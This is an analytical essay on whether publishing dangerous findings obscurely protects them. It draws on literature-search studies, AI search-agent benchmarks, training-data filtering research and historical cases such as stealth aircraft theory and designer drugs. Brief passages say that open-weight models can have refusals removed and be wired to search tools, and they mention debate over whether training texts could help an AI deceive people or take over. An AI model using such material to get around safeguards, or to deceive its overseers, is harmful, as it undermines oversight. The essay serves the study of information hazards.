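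If expert attackers are searching for a paper that hardly anyone reads, it may be closer to the military case than to the public domain, where a paper helps nobody, because the attackers find it and most of the defenders never hear of it.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders as about attackers, namely whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. They also ask how many more people will work on a solution because of the disclosure, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Low readership directly reduces the number of people working on a solution. The other two questions explain why disclosure helps defenders more in some fields than in others. Programmers can patch software, but there is no such remedy for knowing how to enrich uranium, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build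 a better bunker. Locks are again an awkward case. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and acknowledged that the only simple and fully effective countermeasure was to give up master keys. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, ask when a government should release information that terrorists might use. In one of their models, both sides search for weak points, the government to protect them and the terrorists to attack them. General information, such as data about a power grid, speeds up both searches. Searching longer could lead the terrorists to a better target, but it also uses up their resources and gives the government time to protect the places they might have attacked. At some point they stop and attack the best target they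 have found.

Whether to release the information then depends mainly on which side searches more efficiently. If the government finds and fixes weak points much faster, the terrorists do best to attack early, and they are less likely to hit a valuable target. If the terrorists are much faster, any release is harmful. Between these extremes, the government gains more from openness as its lead grows.

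Shapiro and Siegel think that governments usually have a large lead over terrorists, because many independent analysts can work on the problem. They give two examples of friendly experts using public data. Sean Gorman, a doctoral student, mapped the fibre-optic network of the United States and identified its critical choke points. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used performance data from a government website to find a weakness in the fingerprint checks at American borders. They proposed a remedy, and the border programme later adopted a version of it. Terrorists could have read the same data, but their capacity for research varies a good deal. The Weather Underground, a small clandestine American group of the 1970s, had almost none, while al-Qaeda devoted people and money to research when it had a safe haven in Afghanistan in the 1990s.

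These findings limit the objection, since a hostile group that searches may be small, harried and bad at searching. But they do little to support the argument that obscurity makes publication safe. The case for releasing information depends on many defenders using it, and many of them will miss a paper that gets little notice. Some friendly experts will search, as Wein and Baveja did, but a security manager who doesn't know that a weakness exists has no reason to look for a paper about it. When Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 homeland security officials, one from industry said that terrorists and criminals "will normally find the information regardless", while overstretched agencies wouldn't be so diligent. This is only one official's opinion, and the respondents disagreed widely about secrecy, but if it is right, low readership hurts defenders more than attackers.

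Shapiro and Siegel also suggest a way to judge whether terrorists already know of a weakness. Officials should ask whether anyone could casually observe it, and can run a directed internet search as a secondary check. An author could similarly test how easily a paper can be found, but the result depends on who is searching. Someone who searches with a few everyday words will learn roughly what a chance reader could find. To show what an expert could find, the test has to use an expert's search terms and an expert's idea of what the answer should look like.

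## How do people and AI systems find work that few have read?

What an expert finds depends on both the search terms and how much text the database covers. An engineer who wants everything written about how a certain heat-resistant tile behaves might type the obvious words into a database, notice which terms the useful results share, and search again with those. Web of Science indexes titles, abstracts and keywords, while Google Scholar also searches the full text of articles. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) searched both for the exact phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Web of Science returned 11 results and Google Scholar returned 183.

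The engineer then reads the best few papers and follows their reference lists back to older work. Citation databases also list the later papers that cite a given one, so the engineer can search forwards too. A forward search can find even a paper that nobody cites, because that paper still cites others. If it cites a classic in the field, it appears on the list of papers that cite the classic. It may be number 900 on that list, but a patient specialist can search within the list or sort it by date.

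Some documents aren't in any index, so the engineer also writes to colleagues, who may know of a thesis or a company report. English keywords won't match a Japanese article unless the journal supplies an English abstract, and reading the full article used to require paying a translator. Machine translation now takes seconds and is usually good enough for a specialist to judge whether the article is worth studying further.

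### What does each route turn up?

Greenhalgh and Peacock (2005), in *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, measured how much these steps contribute by auditing their own review of how innovations spread through healthcare organisations, a subject scattered across 13 research traditions. The team had scanned more than 6,000 abstracts and titles, appraised 1,004 full texts and cited 495 of them.

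Only 30% of the 495 came from the searches planned at the outset, which covered 15 databases and involved going through 32 journals by hand. Following references backwards and citations forwards, which researchers call snowballing, produced 51%. Another 24% came from what the team and its contacts already knew. (The shares add up to a little over 100%, presumably because some sources turned up by more than one route.)

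The methods also differed in how much time they took. Searching the databases took a librarian two weeks and produced one useful paper every 40 minutes. Going through the journals by hand took a month and produced 24 papers, or one every nine hours. Forward citation tracking took about a day, produced a useful paper every 15 minutes, and found three systematic reviews that every other method had missed. Greenhalgh and Peacock call snowballing especially powerful for finding good sources in obscure places. Five papers were found by chance, including one from someone in a coffee queue who didn't know about the project.

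This was a single review of an unusually broad subject. In a tidier field, keyword searches find most of the relevant papers. For reviews of medical treatments, Greenhalgh and Peacock cite figures showing that four standard databases hold most of the good trials, and that searching 26 more added only 2.4%. So a dangerous result is probably easy to find by keyword in a field with settled terms, while following references works better in a scattered one.

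Asking people is less predictable. *Searching and synthesising 'grey literature' and 'grey information' in public health*, a study of material published outside journals, mentions one earlier review in which informants supplied 70% of the items and another in which they added little to the database searches. It also describes requests that passed through several people before anyone had an answer. A hostile searcher is at some disadvantage because a question to a colleague reveals what the asker wants, though an ordinary technical question from a graduate student would hardly stand out.

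Finding a document depends most on luck when few copies exist. Bawden's *Forgotten and undiscovered knowledge* describes an important piece of information that searchers found only in an out-of-date printed reference book, which had survived largely by chance.

### What do experts overlook?

Experts who find every paper in their own field may still miss what those papers imply when combined with papers from another field. The information scientist Don Swanson called such implications "undiscovered public knowledge". In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe one group of papers showing that A affects B and another showing that B affects C. Anyone who read both groups could infer that A might affect C, but the two groups never cite each other and no third paper cites them together, so the published record gives no sign that anyone has made the connection.

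Swanson's first example linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that patients with Raynaud's can have abnormally viscous blood. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's and found no clue to the connection in their references. He had published the medical argument in 1986, and he reported that two years later doctors at Albany Medical College tested fish oil on 32 patients and concluded that it might help them tolerate cold. His second example linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections, and more than a dozen research groups later reported supporting evidence.

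Snowballing doesn't work across a gap like this, because there are no citations to follow. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program to help find connections between two subjects that the user chooses. It collects the titles of articles on each subject from a medical database and lists the words that occur in both sets, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. An expert then has to decide which shared words point to a real connection.

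The connection need not be causal. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, adds hidden refutations, where a published result contradicts a hypothesis but nobody has noticed, and weak pieces of evidence that become persuasive when someone collects them.

A dangerous result split between two literatures is better protected than one in an unread paper, because a searcher who wants a method for C has no reason to look under A. No author controls this protection, since each half may look harmless to the people who publish it.

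### Papers that wake up

Neglect can also last for decades and then end. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied papers that received few citations for years and then a burst of them. Earlier researchers had chosen their own cut-offs for how long a paper must sleep. Ke and colleagues replaced these with a single number, B, which compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its best year:

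B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from publication to the best year.

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. If a paper gets no citations for ten years and then gets ten in year ten, the line rises by one a year and B is 45. If the same ten citations come in year twenty, B is 95. A paper whose citations grow steadily has a B of zero.

Across 22 million papers, B varied continuously from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties. Many of the extreme cases became influential more than fifty years after publication. Citations to a 1958 method for making graphitic oxide began to rise sharply in 2007, and citations to a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson on fitting lines and planes to points did so in 2002. A 1977 anthropological study of conflict in a small group went almost unnoticed for about thirty years, until network researchers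 adopted its data as a standard test.

The last case is typical in that the interest came from outside the field. For about 80% of the thousand most extreme sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Publishing in an obscure subfield hides a finding only if outsiders don't look there, but late discoverers are mostly outsiders who have met a new problem.

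Not all of these papers were obscure during the years they were rarely cited. One is the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete, and Einstein was already famous when it was published. The data also exclude papers that were never cited, so they show that neglected papers can later gain attention, but not how often this happens.

### The cost of finding

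American privacy lawyers call it practical obscurity when information is protected only by the difficulty of finding it. The legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman trace the idea in *The Case for Online Obscurity* to a 1989 Supreme Court case in which journalists had asked the government for a person's criminal record. The separate entries were public, but collecting them would have meant searching courthouses and police stations around the country. The Court saw a "vast difference" between these scattered records and a computerised summary, and held that the summary deserved protection.

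A New Jersey case shows how a searchable database can end the protection of obscurity. A company requested a county's property records in bulk to build one. The records contained social security numbers, which anyone could already read at the clerk's office. The state's supreme court ordered the county to remove the numbers before releasing the records, because the database would have eliminated their practical obscurity by making them much easier to find.

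Hartzog and Stutzman list four things that make online information less obscure: search engines can find it, no password is needed to read it, it identifies the person concerned, and the reader can understand it. The first two are usually true of an openly posted paper. The third hardly matters for a scientific result, and an expert can work out much of what is unclear. One law review article they cite says that before search engines, practical obscurity protected people from "all but skilled investigators or highly motivated researchers". AI now makes searching easier for everyone else.

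### How does an AI system search?

A search agent is a language model that can use a search engine and open documents. Given a question, it drafts a plan, splits the question into queries, and looks through the results. It opens the promising ones, takes new terms and references from them, and writes further queries until it has an answer or runs out of time. In effect, it combines keyword search with snowballing. *DeepXiv-SDK* (2026) describes a way to reduce how much the agent reads. The agent first looks at headers and previews, as a person skims abstracts, and reads whole sections only when necessary.

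Using AI agents to read the literature saves a great deal of labour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of ten dollars per million input tokens (word fragments), so reading a 15,000-token paper once costs 15 cents. Greenhalgh and Peacock's team appraised 1,004 texts, and reading that many papers of this length would cost about $150. A real search would cost more, because agents reread material and their output also costs money, but it would still cost far less than six researchers' time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that its agents, where they had access, read more of the literature than its human authors could, and did so faster and across fields.

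BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions that test whether agents can track down hard-to-find facts. The question writers started from a fact and worked backwards to a question whose short answer is easy to check but difficult to find. One example asks for a conference paper from a six-year period, given only where its first and fourth authors studied as undergraduates. Anyone can verify the answer in a few minutes, but finding it directly could mean checking who wrote thousands of papers and where they studied. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers also confirmed that the models of the time, including an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent, couldn't solve the questions.

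When OpenAI had human trainers try the questions in BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, without AI help, they gave up on about 71% of them after up to two hours each. GPT-4o with web browsing scored 1.9%, and the released version of Deep Research scored 51.5%. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a collection of benchmark results, lists 68.9% for the later ChatGPT agent. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for its own earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

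Being hard to find now offers little protection for a fact that is on the open web and that the searcher can describe. Someone looking for a dangerous result has a somewhat different task, because they have no guarantee that the answer exists. The BrowseComp benchmark also doesn't measure how much of the scientific literature an agent can reach.

### What do AI literature searches miss?

AI tools miss many articles, though often for reasons that have little to do with readership. In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five AI tools to find as many articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume" as possible. They compared the results with 102 such articles that researchers had assembled for an earlier review. OpenAI's two tools did best, with 42 of the 102 for Codex and 40 for Deep Research. Google's Gemini Deep Research found 16. Anthropic's Claude Code found 15, and the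 web version of Claude found only 7. Together the tools found 57.

Most of the 102 articles mention the pattern only in passing, and someone searching for a specific purpose could do without those. But each tool found only 4 to 12 of the 18 articles that discuss it substantially.

The five tools mostly missed the same articles. If their misses had been independent, about 24 of the 102 articles would have been missed by all five, but all five missed 45. The true number may be lower because Gemini counted 19 further articles without naming them, but even if all 19 were among the 45, the misses would overlap more than chance predicts. The main reason the tools missed the same articles was access. When Al Kalbani signed in to a university library and ran two of the tools again, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15.

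Other barriers were unrelated to payment. One publisher's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of that publisher's 11 articles before the login, although they are free to read after a year. The site didn't block Codex, which found 8. Another publisher stores older issues of the magazine Weather as scanned images, so a search can't match phrases in them, and the tools found only 2 of the 11 articles from before 2005.

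*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) estimates that systems restricted to open-access material may miss about half of the relevant literature, depending on the field. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* goes further and argues that a paywall used to slow research down but now removes a paper from any research that agents do.

AI agents change which papers are obscure. An agent working from the open web may be unable to find a widely cited article from the 1970s that was scanned and put behind a paywall. But it can reach a preprint with forty readers, posted last month as searchable text on a free server, about as easily as anything in science. Posting a risky result there because few people would notice it does little to hide it from agents. The barriers that work against agents, such as paywalls, are weak against an organised group, which can employ someone with a library login or use a pirate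 site.

Agents have more trouble finding papers when they don't know what words to search for. *Inspire* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 476 open computer science problems with the solutions removed and asked them to find earlier papers that would help. The best agent scored 0.284 on a measure where 1 is a perfect top-ten list. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) set a similar task, finding papers that inspired new research, and about half of the target papers did not appear in any of an agent's searches. In some runs, the agent narrowed its follow-up queries to one subtopic and missed papers that a broader first search would have returned. The agents also discarded many of the right papers they did find.

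*ScholarQuest* (2026) found that greater search effort did not consistently produce better evidence. But running the same agent again can give quite different results. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature with large language models* (2026), seven agents each searched five times for old papers on a heart-muscle protein. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, found between 37% and 74% of an expert's list, depending on the run. A searcher who runs the agent several times and pools the results should therefore find more papers than one who runs it once.

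Some of the lowest scores come from slightly older systems. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent retrieved 21% of the papers that experts had cited in surveys, and newer agents reached at most 25% in a second test. In *SciNet* (2026), systems had to pick out the most novel or disruptive papers, and even the best system missed more than 95% of them. That is mildly reassuring about a searcher who has no particular result in mind and hopes an agent will find a valuable paper that others have overlooked.

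This evidence is less reassuring about a group that knows what it needs. These studies mostly measure recall, the share of all relevant papers that a search retrieves. Someone writing a review needs high recall, but a group whose project lacks one piece may need only one paper. Ding and colleagues found that agents were better at recovering one isolated earlier paper than at assembling a broad set. A result spread over several papers is therefore safer than a result in one, at least from today's agents.

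### Does a model remember what it read once?

An AI system can also relay a paper's contents without searching for it, if the paper was in the text used to train the model. Developers collect that text from the web with automated crawlers and train the model on whatever they keep. Training processes an unread forum post the same way as a famous one, so a model can learn from work that nobody reads.

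But language models often fail to recall facts that appear in few of their training documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The large model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. When the researchers deleted relevant documents and retrained a smaller model, its accuracy on those questions fell, so the documents themselves mattered. Larger models did better, but the team extrapolated that a model would have to be impossibly large to answer questions about the rarest facts well. Giving a model the relevant documents along with the question mostly solved the problem.

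Models have improved greatly since then, but there are theoretical reasons to expect rare facts to stay difficult. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) study facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from that training should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Even so, models can sometimes reproduce rare text. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted passages from GPT-2 that occurred in only one of its training documents.

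A scientific insight follows from other facts, so a model may learn part of it from related papers or work it out. Exact measurements and procedural details are more like birthdays, which can't be deduced from other facts, so a model is probably least likely to reproduce those parts of an unread paper from memory.

Alignment theorists disagree about how much this matters for their own writing. One thought that including alignment research in training data was usually good, because it could make AI systems better at such research, but worried that some texts might also help a system deceive people. Another considered the question minor, because a system able to take over the world could think of the ideas itself and a few extra documents wouldn't change its motives.

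A model that has forgotten a paper may still have learned the vocabulary of its field, and can give a beginner the search terms that only an expert used to have. Better search is most worrying when the same system can also explain what it finds. In the earlier example, where half the searchers were experts and half were novices, 41% of searches led to a paper the searcher could use. If AI raised the novices' chance of finding the paper from 0.1 to 0.9 and changed nothing else, the total would rise only to 45%. If it also raised their chance of using the paper from 0.1 to 0.5, the total would be 63%.

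### Can developers leave dangerous texts out?

Developers can filter hazardous documents from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out material related to biological threats. They flagged documents that contained certain terms, had a classifier judge the flagged ones, and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left. Compared with models trained on unfiltered text, the filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject and about as well on others. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text better than models with safeguards added after training.

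Other developers have also had partial success with filtering training data. In 2025, Anthropic reported that filtering cut a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by a third, without a noticeable loss elsewhere. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they found that this method did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep, and that filtering became more effective as models grew.

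Filtering a document out of a model's training data does not remove it from the web. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool. A filtered model with web access can therefore fetch a paper it never trained on and summarise it for the user. Companies can train their agents to refuse such requests, but people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove the refusals and connect the model to any search engine.

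Filters also depend on someone having recognised the danger. A list of terms and a classifier can catch a document about a known pathogen, but they would probably let through a little-read theoretical paper whose harmful use nobody has yet noticed.

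## Which little-read findings were found and used by outsiders?

In 1962 Soviet officials allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Defence Ministry's main radar institute in Moscow, to publish a better way to calculate how radio waves scatter off metal objects with sharp edges. By the usual account, they did so because they saw no significant military or economic value in the work. In the 1970s American engineers used it to design stealth aircraft, which reflect so little of a radar's signal that air defences struggle to detect them.

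### Who found Ufimtsev?

The American stealth programme, which began in 1974, aimed to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could detect an aircraft to a tenth of what it had been. This meant reducing the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it appears on radar, by a factor of 10,000, because the cross-section varies with the fourth power of that distance. According to Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, the aircraft's shape mattered more than any radar-absorbing coating, so engineers had to predict how a given shape would scatter radar waves.

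A common method, physical optics, treats each lit patch of metal as part of an endless flat sheet. The incoming wave sets up an electric current in the patch, and the current sends out the wave that the radar picks up. The method goes wrong near an edge, where the real current is different. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, wrote the current as

j = j⁰ + j¹,

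where j⁰ is the flat-sheet current and j¹ is the extra current near edges and bends. He never gave a formula for j¹ itself. He worked out the wave it produces by treating each edge as the edge of an infinite wedge, a case that mathematicians had already solved exactly.

In the book's foreword, a colleague, L. A. Vaynshteyn, pointed out that some of the results were "of interest for radar", so the story that officials saw no military value in this work needs some qualifying. Perhaps the officials knew about the radar connection but couldn't see what anyone would do with it. Applying the theory to a whole aircraft took immense calculation, which became practical only as computers improved.

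*History of Stealth Aircraft* (Greenspun, 2016) reproduces the popular account of the discovery, from the memoir of Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's advanced projects unit, the Skunk Works. In that account, a young engineer named Denys Overholser told Rich he had found a way to calculate the radar returns from a wing's surface and edge and combine them. The method was deep inside a long, dense Russian paper that the Air Force had only recently translated. Rich thought of the paper that "only a nerd's nerd would have waded through it" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Denys Overholser, Stealth Pioneer Whose Work Led to the F-117, Dies*). Overholser wrote a program that added up the returns from an aircraft made of flat facets, and his faceted design led to the F-117, which American pilots flew over Baghdad in 1991.

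Rich's details are a little off. He called the work a paper, but it was a 243-page book. He also said it was published nine years before Overholser found it, which would mean he found it in 1971, the year it was translated. Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026) places the find in the mid-1970s, so the gap was closer to thirteen years.

By then Northrop, Lockheed's rival, had already used Ufimtsev's theory. Mitzner (1974), in *Incremental Length Diffraction Coefficients*, described research that Northrop did for the Air Force between December 1970 and June 1973. The Air Force wanted a partly automated system for computing the radar cross-sections of aircraft and other aerospace vehicles. The more commonly used theory of diffraction gave poor answers for rectangular and trapezoidal plates, so Northrop's engineers turned to Ufimtsev's. His edge formulas covered only certain combinations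 of incoming and outgoing directions, so Mitzner generalised them to all directions and checked the results against measurements on metal plates.

In *#BookReview*, a review of Westwick's 2020 history of stealth, Hankins adds that Northrop's engineers had asked for the translation that Lockheed later used. Westwick writes that the American teams, "especially at Northrop", recognised Ufimtsev's theory as a major breakthrough. Two people at the company liked it so much that they used to sing his name to the tune of a college football song. According to some accounts, though, Northrop designed its entry for the first stealth contest, which it lost to Lockheed, without his method.

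The Northrop version is more worrying for an author who relies on obscurity. If Rich's story were complete, the discovery would have depended on one unusually patient reader. At Northrop, a team with a specific gap in its methods searched for a way to fill it and found a Russian book, even during the Cold War, much like the imaginary rocket engineer who searches the literature on heat-resistant tiles. A first search can also make the next one much easier. The Air Force approved the translation for unlimited public release, so Overholser could read in English what Northrop had needed a translator for.

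The book was probably also less obscure than the story suggests. Ufimtsev had been publishing the results in journals since 1957, and he discussed the leading American theory. Westwick notes that he kept up with unclassified American work on scattering. Americans in the same small field had several ways of learning his name, even if others had forgotten it.

The book's effect is harder to judge. The Air Force had been paying for research on radar scattering since the 1950s, much of it at universities in Michigan and Ohio, and Northrop had set up its own radar physics group in the early 1960s. Mitzner mentions a competing American theory that handled more cases than the standard one, though fewer than Northrop's. American theorists might well have closed the gap without the book after a few more years. Their experience also allowed them to use the book, which puts them in Shevlane and Dafoe's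 Goldilocks zone, able to apply a result they had not yet produced.

Westwick reports that Soviet analysts learned of the stealth programme by 1975, within a year of the first concept studies, from American trade magazines such as Aviation Week. These magazines were widely read, so the episode is little evidence about obscurity, but it shows how thoroughly a state may read what its rivals print. Conflicting reports provided a different kind of protection. Published estimates of the radar cross-section of a later stealth bomber, the B-2, ranged from five square metres to a millionth of a square metre, so an analyst who collected every article would still have had to guess which figure was right.

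### Who else reads medicinal chemistry?

Groups much smaller than a state or an aircraft company also read technical journals for ideas. In *Legal highs*, a January 2011 essay in Nature, Nichols described what happened to some of his own papers. A chemist at Purdue University, he began studying MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, in 1982 because he thought drugs like it might help in psychotherapy. Between 1992 and 1997, his laboratory published three papers on how rats responded to MTA, a related molecule that looked like a possible antidepressant.

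People Nichols didn't know made MTA into tablets called "flatliners". By 2002, investigators had associated six deaths with the drug. Some of those who died had also taken other drugs or very large doses, but Nichols said that knowing this did not make him feel any better.

Nichols thought the makers produced MTA solely because rats had responded to it as they did to ecstasy. The same papers also reported that MTA causes nerve cells to release serotonin and stops the body from breaking it down. A knowledgeable person who read them carefully might have realised that the combination could be fatal, but readers would have had to work this out for themselves, because the laboratory never tested whether its molecules were safe for people.

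European drug officials were assessing the risks of MTA by 1999, seven years after the first of the three papers and two years after the last.

In 2010 the Wall Street Journal described a later and more systematic search, in which a European entrepreneur and his chief chemist went through the scientific literature looking for "legal highs", drugs that no law yet banned. They said Nichols's work had been "especially valuable". They needed a steady supply of new molecules rather than any particular one, because each would lose its commercial value once governments controlled it.

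That makes them unlike the searchers in the earlier calculations, who look for a single result. A group that has profited from one of an author's papers can watch for the next, and will find it however few other people read it. Nichols had known for more than a decade that amateur chemists were following his publications. His laboratory once decided not to study or publish on a molecule it knew to be very toxic.

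The people trying to limit the harm were slower to use Nichols's papers. The papers had been available to forensic chemists all along, but the chemists had no reason to pick out those molecules until somebody started selling them. Forensic laboratories then began asking Nichols for samples of drugs they suspected were on the black market, because the drugs were so new that the laboratories had no reference material.

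John Huffman, a chemist at Clemson University in South Carolina, had a similar experience on a larger scale. Starting in the 1980s, his laboratory used American government funding to make more than 400 compounds that act on the same brain receptors as cannabis, in order to understand those receptors. In the 1990s he published on one of them, JWH-018, which carries his initials. In December 2008 German chemists identified it in Spice, a smoking mixture that shops sold as incense. The sellers wanted a legal drug that felt like cannabis and didn't show up in ordinary drug tests.

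Papers like Huffman's are unusually useful to people looking for a drug to sell. Pharmacologists compare large families of related molecules to learn which features matter, and they report how strongly each molecule acts on a receptor. A seller can use the comparison as a catalogue and, if a government bans one molecule, move to another without doing another search.

Nobody seems to have counted how many new drugs began this way. The European Union's drugs agency was monitoring more than 1,000 new psychoactive substances at the end of 2024, but it groups them by chemical family, not by where the makers got the idea. A count would be difficult because some substances appear in a paper, a patent and an online forum, and others are small variations that a competent chemist could have thought of without reading anything.

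### Old papers with new readers

Several drug makers have used much older papers. In 1976 a chemistry student in Maryland began making an opioid for his own use after reading about it in a 1947 paper. One batch contained an impurity called MPTP, which kills the same brain cells that people lose in Parkinson's disease, and within days he could barely move or speak. Doctors published his case in 1979 in the first volume of Psychiatry Research.

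In 1982 drug users in northern California began arriving at hospitals with the same symptoms after injecting what dealers had sold them as a new synthetic heroin. The neurologist William Langston and his colleagues traced the damage to MPTP, and the 1979 case report helped them do it. So both kinds of reader found little-known papers. The student found the one that told him about a drug, and the doctors found the one that explained the poisoning, but only once they had patients to explain. As a warning, the case report had reached none of the people who needed it. (Researchers later gave MPTP to animals to study Parkinson's disease, so this particular chain of reading also did a lot of good.)

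Forgotten steroids were more useful to cheating athletes than famous ones because sports laboratories in the early 2000s mostly tested for substances they already knew about. Patrick Arnold, an Illinois chemist who supplied the BALCO laboratory in California, looked for candidates in decades-old literature. One was norbolethone, which a drug company had developed in the 1960s and never sold. Don Catlin's laboratory in Los Angeles identified it in an athlete's urine in 2002. Another, first described in the early 1960s, came to light in 2005.

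Obscurity made the old papers more attractive, because the testers had not read them either and Arnold's customers were paying for that ignorance. The same could be true of any misuse that depends on surprise, since an attacker trying to evade a detection system has a reason to prefer the method its designers are least likely to have read about.

Arnold also shows that a skilled reader can go beyond the literature. BALCO's best-known steroid, THG, was a new molecule he derived from an existing medicine. Testers learned of it in 2003 because a coach sent them a used syringe, and they could hardly have found it by reading more old papers.

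The longest delay was for the nitazenes, a family of very strong opioids that chemists at the Swiss company CIBA developed in the late 1950s. No company brought one to market. A few isolated makers produced them over the following decades, but they spread widely only after 2019, when China controlled the whole fentanyl family and sellers needed a substitute. Nitazenes have since killed people in many countries, and in 2023 they were involved in a large share of drug deaths in Estonia and Latvia. Some of the newer versions don't appear in the CIBA papers, so makers are now designing their own.

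For most of the sixty years that the CIBA papers' findings stayed safe, drug dealers had heroin and later fentanyl, and needed nothing else. Once they wanted a replacement, they seem to have found one almost immediately, so those sixty years of safety should not be credited to the papers' obscurity. In the earlier formula, the chance that anyone would search was low for most of that time, but the chance that a search would succeed may have been high throughout.

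### Did safety research help build better AI?

AI alignment researchers have a disputed case from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. They argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it.

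Nine months later, a group based mostly at Stanford released H3, a new design for language models, and said the work on induction heads had helped inspire it. The group wanted to process long texts with less computation. Standard models use a mechanism called attention, which compares every word with every other, so the computation grows as n², where n is the length of the text. H3 mostly replaces attention with a state space model, which processes the text in order while updating a running summary, and its computation grows as n log n. If a text grows from 1,000 words to 100,000, attention needs 10,000 times as much computation and H3 about 167 times as much.

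Earlier state space models had been worse than attention at language. The Stanford group found that they did badly on small artificial tasks, one of which required the look-back-and-copy behaviour of an induction head. It then designed H3 to do well on those tasks. At a small scale, H3 nearly matched a standard model at predicting ordinary text, and a hybrid that kept two layers of attention did slightly better than the standard model.

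One alignment researcher presented H3 as the first real example of a danger that people had discussed only in theory, that interpretability research might speed up AI instead of making it safer. A sceptic replied that other groups had credited interpretability for their advances before, and that none of those advances had found its way into the leading models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow, and the sceptic expected the same here. But the sceptic also conceded that the argument had a weakness. If very few advances last, then a handful of failures is poor evidence about the next one, and a single success could matter a great deal. Another participant pointed out that interpretability had inspired more attempts to improve AI's abilities than attempts to align it. (The quarrel over whether to publish such research at all grew partly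 out of this case.)

State space models lasted longer than the sceptic expected. In December 2023 one of H3's creators helped release Mamba, which built on H3's design and used an induction-head task as one of its tests. AI21 Labs, NVIDIA and IBM later released large models that combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers, much like the small H3 hybrid. Descendants of H3 also became useful for modelling DNA. Attention is still used, though, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use any of this work.

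It is also unclear how much of the line's success is due to interpretability. AI researchers were already working on state space models for long sequences before 2022, and they had been testing models on similar recall tasks since the 2010s. The Stanford group might have diagnosed the problem without Anthropic's paper, though perhaps somewhat later.

The case is weak evidence about obscurity, because Anthropic is a prominent company and AI researchers widely read its work on induction heads. It is more relevant to the hope that friendly and hostile searchers will ask different questions. People who wanted to understand language models and people who wanted to make them cheaper needed the same explanation of how a model recalls earlier text, and the second group was using it within a year.

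### What do the delays measure?

| Finding | Published | First known use by outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 2022 | 2022 | 9 months |
| MTA | 1992 | by 1999 | 7 years or less |
| Ufimtsev's theory | 1962 | by 1973 | 11 years or less |
| JWH-018 | 1990s | by 2008 | 10 to 18 years |
| Opioid behind the first MPTP case | 1947 | 1976 | 29 years |
| Norbolethone | 1960s | by 2002 | about 35 to 40 years |
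| Nitazenes | late 1950s | 2019 (widespread use) | about 60 years |

Each delay includes the time before somebody wanted the result and the time that person then took to find it. An author who relies on obscurity is counting on the second period being long. The dates don't show how long each period lasted, but in several of these cases the first was probably much longer. Northrop's contract began in December 1970 and the translation is dated 1971, so its engineers may have needed only months to find a book that had been in print for nine years.

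The dates are also when somebody noticed the use, which may have begun much earlier. German chemists identified JWH-018 in 2008, but shops had already been selling Spice for several years.

### How often does this happen?

These cases show that outsiders sometimes find and use little-read work, but not how often. We know of each one because a search succeeded and its results became visible, in a new aircraft, a death or a positive drug test. People who search and find nothing don't generally report it, so a thousand failed searches would not have changed this list.

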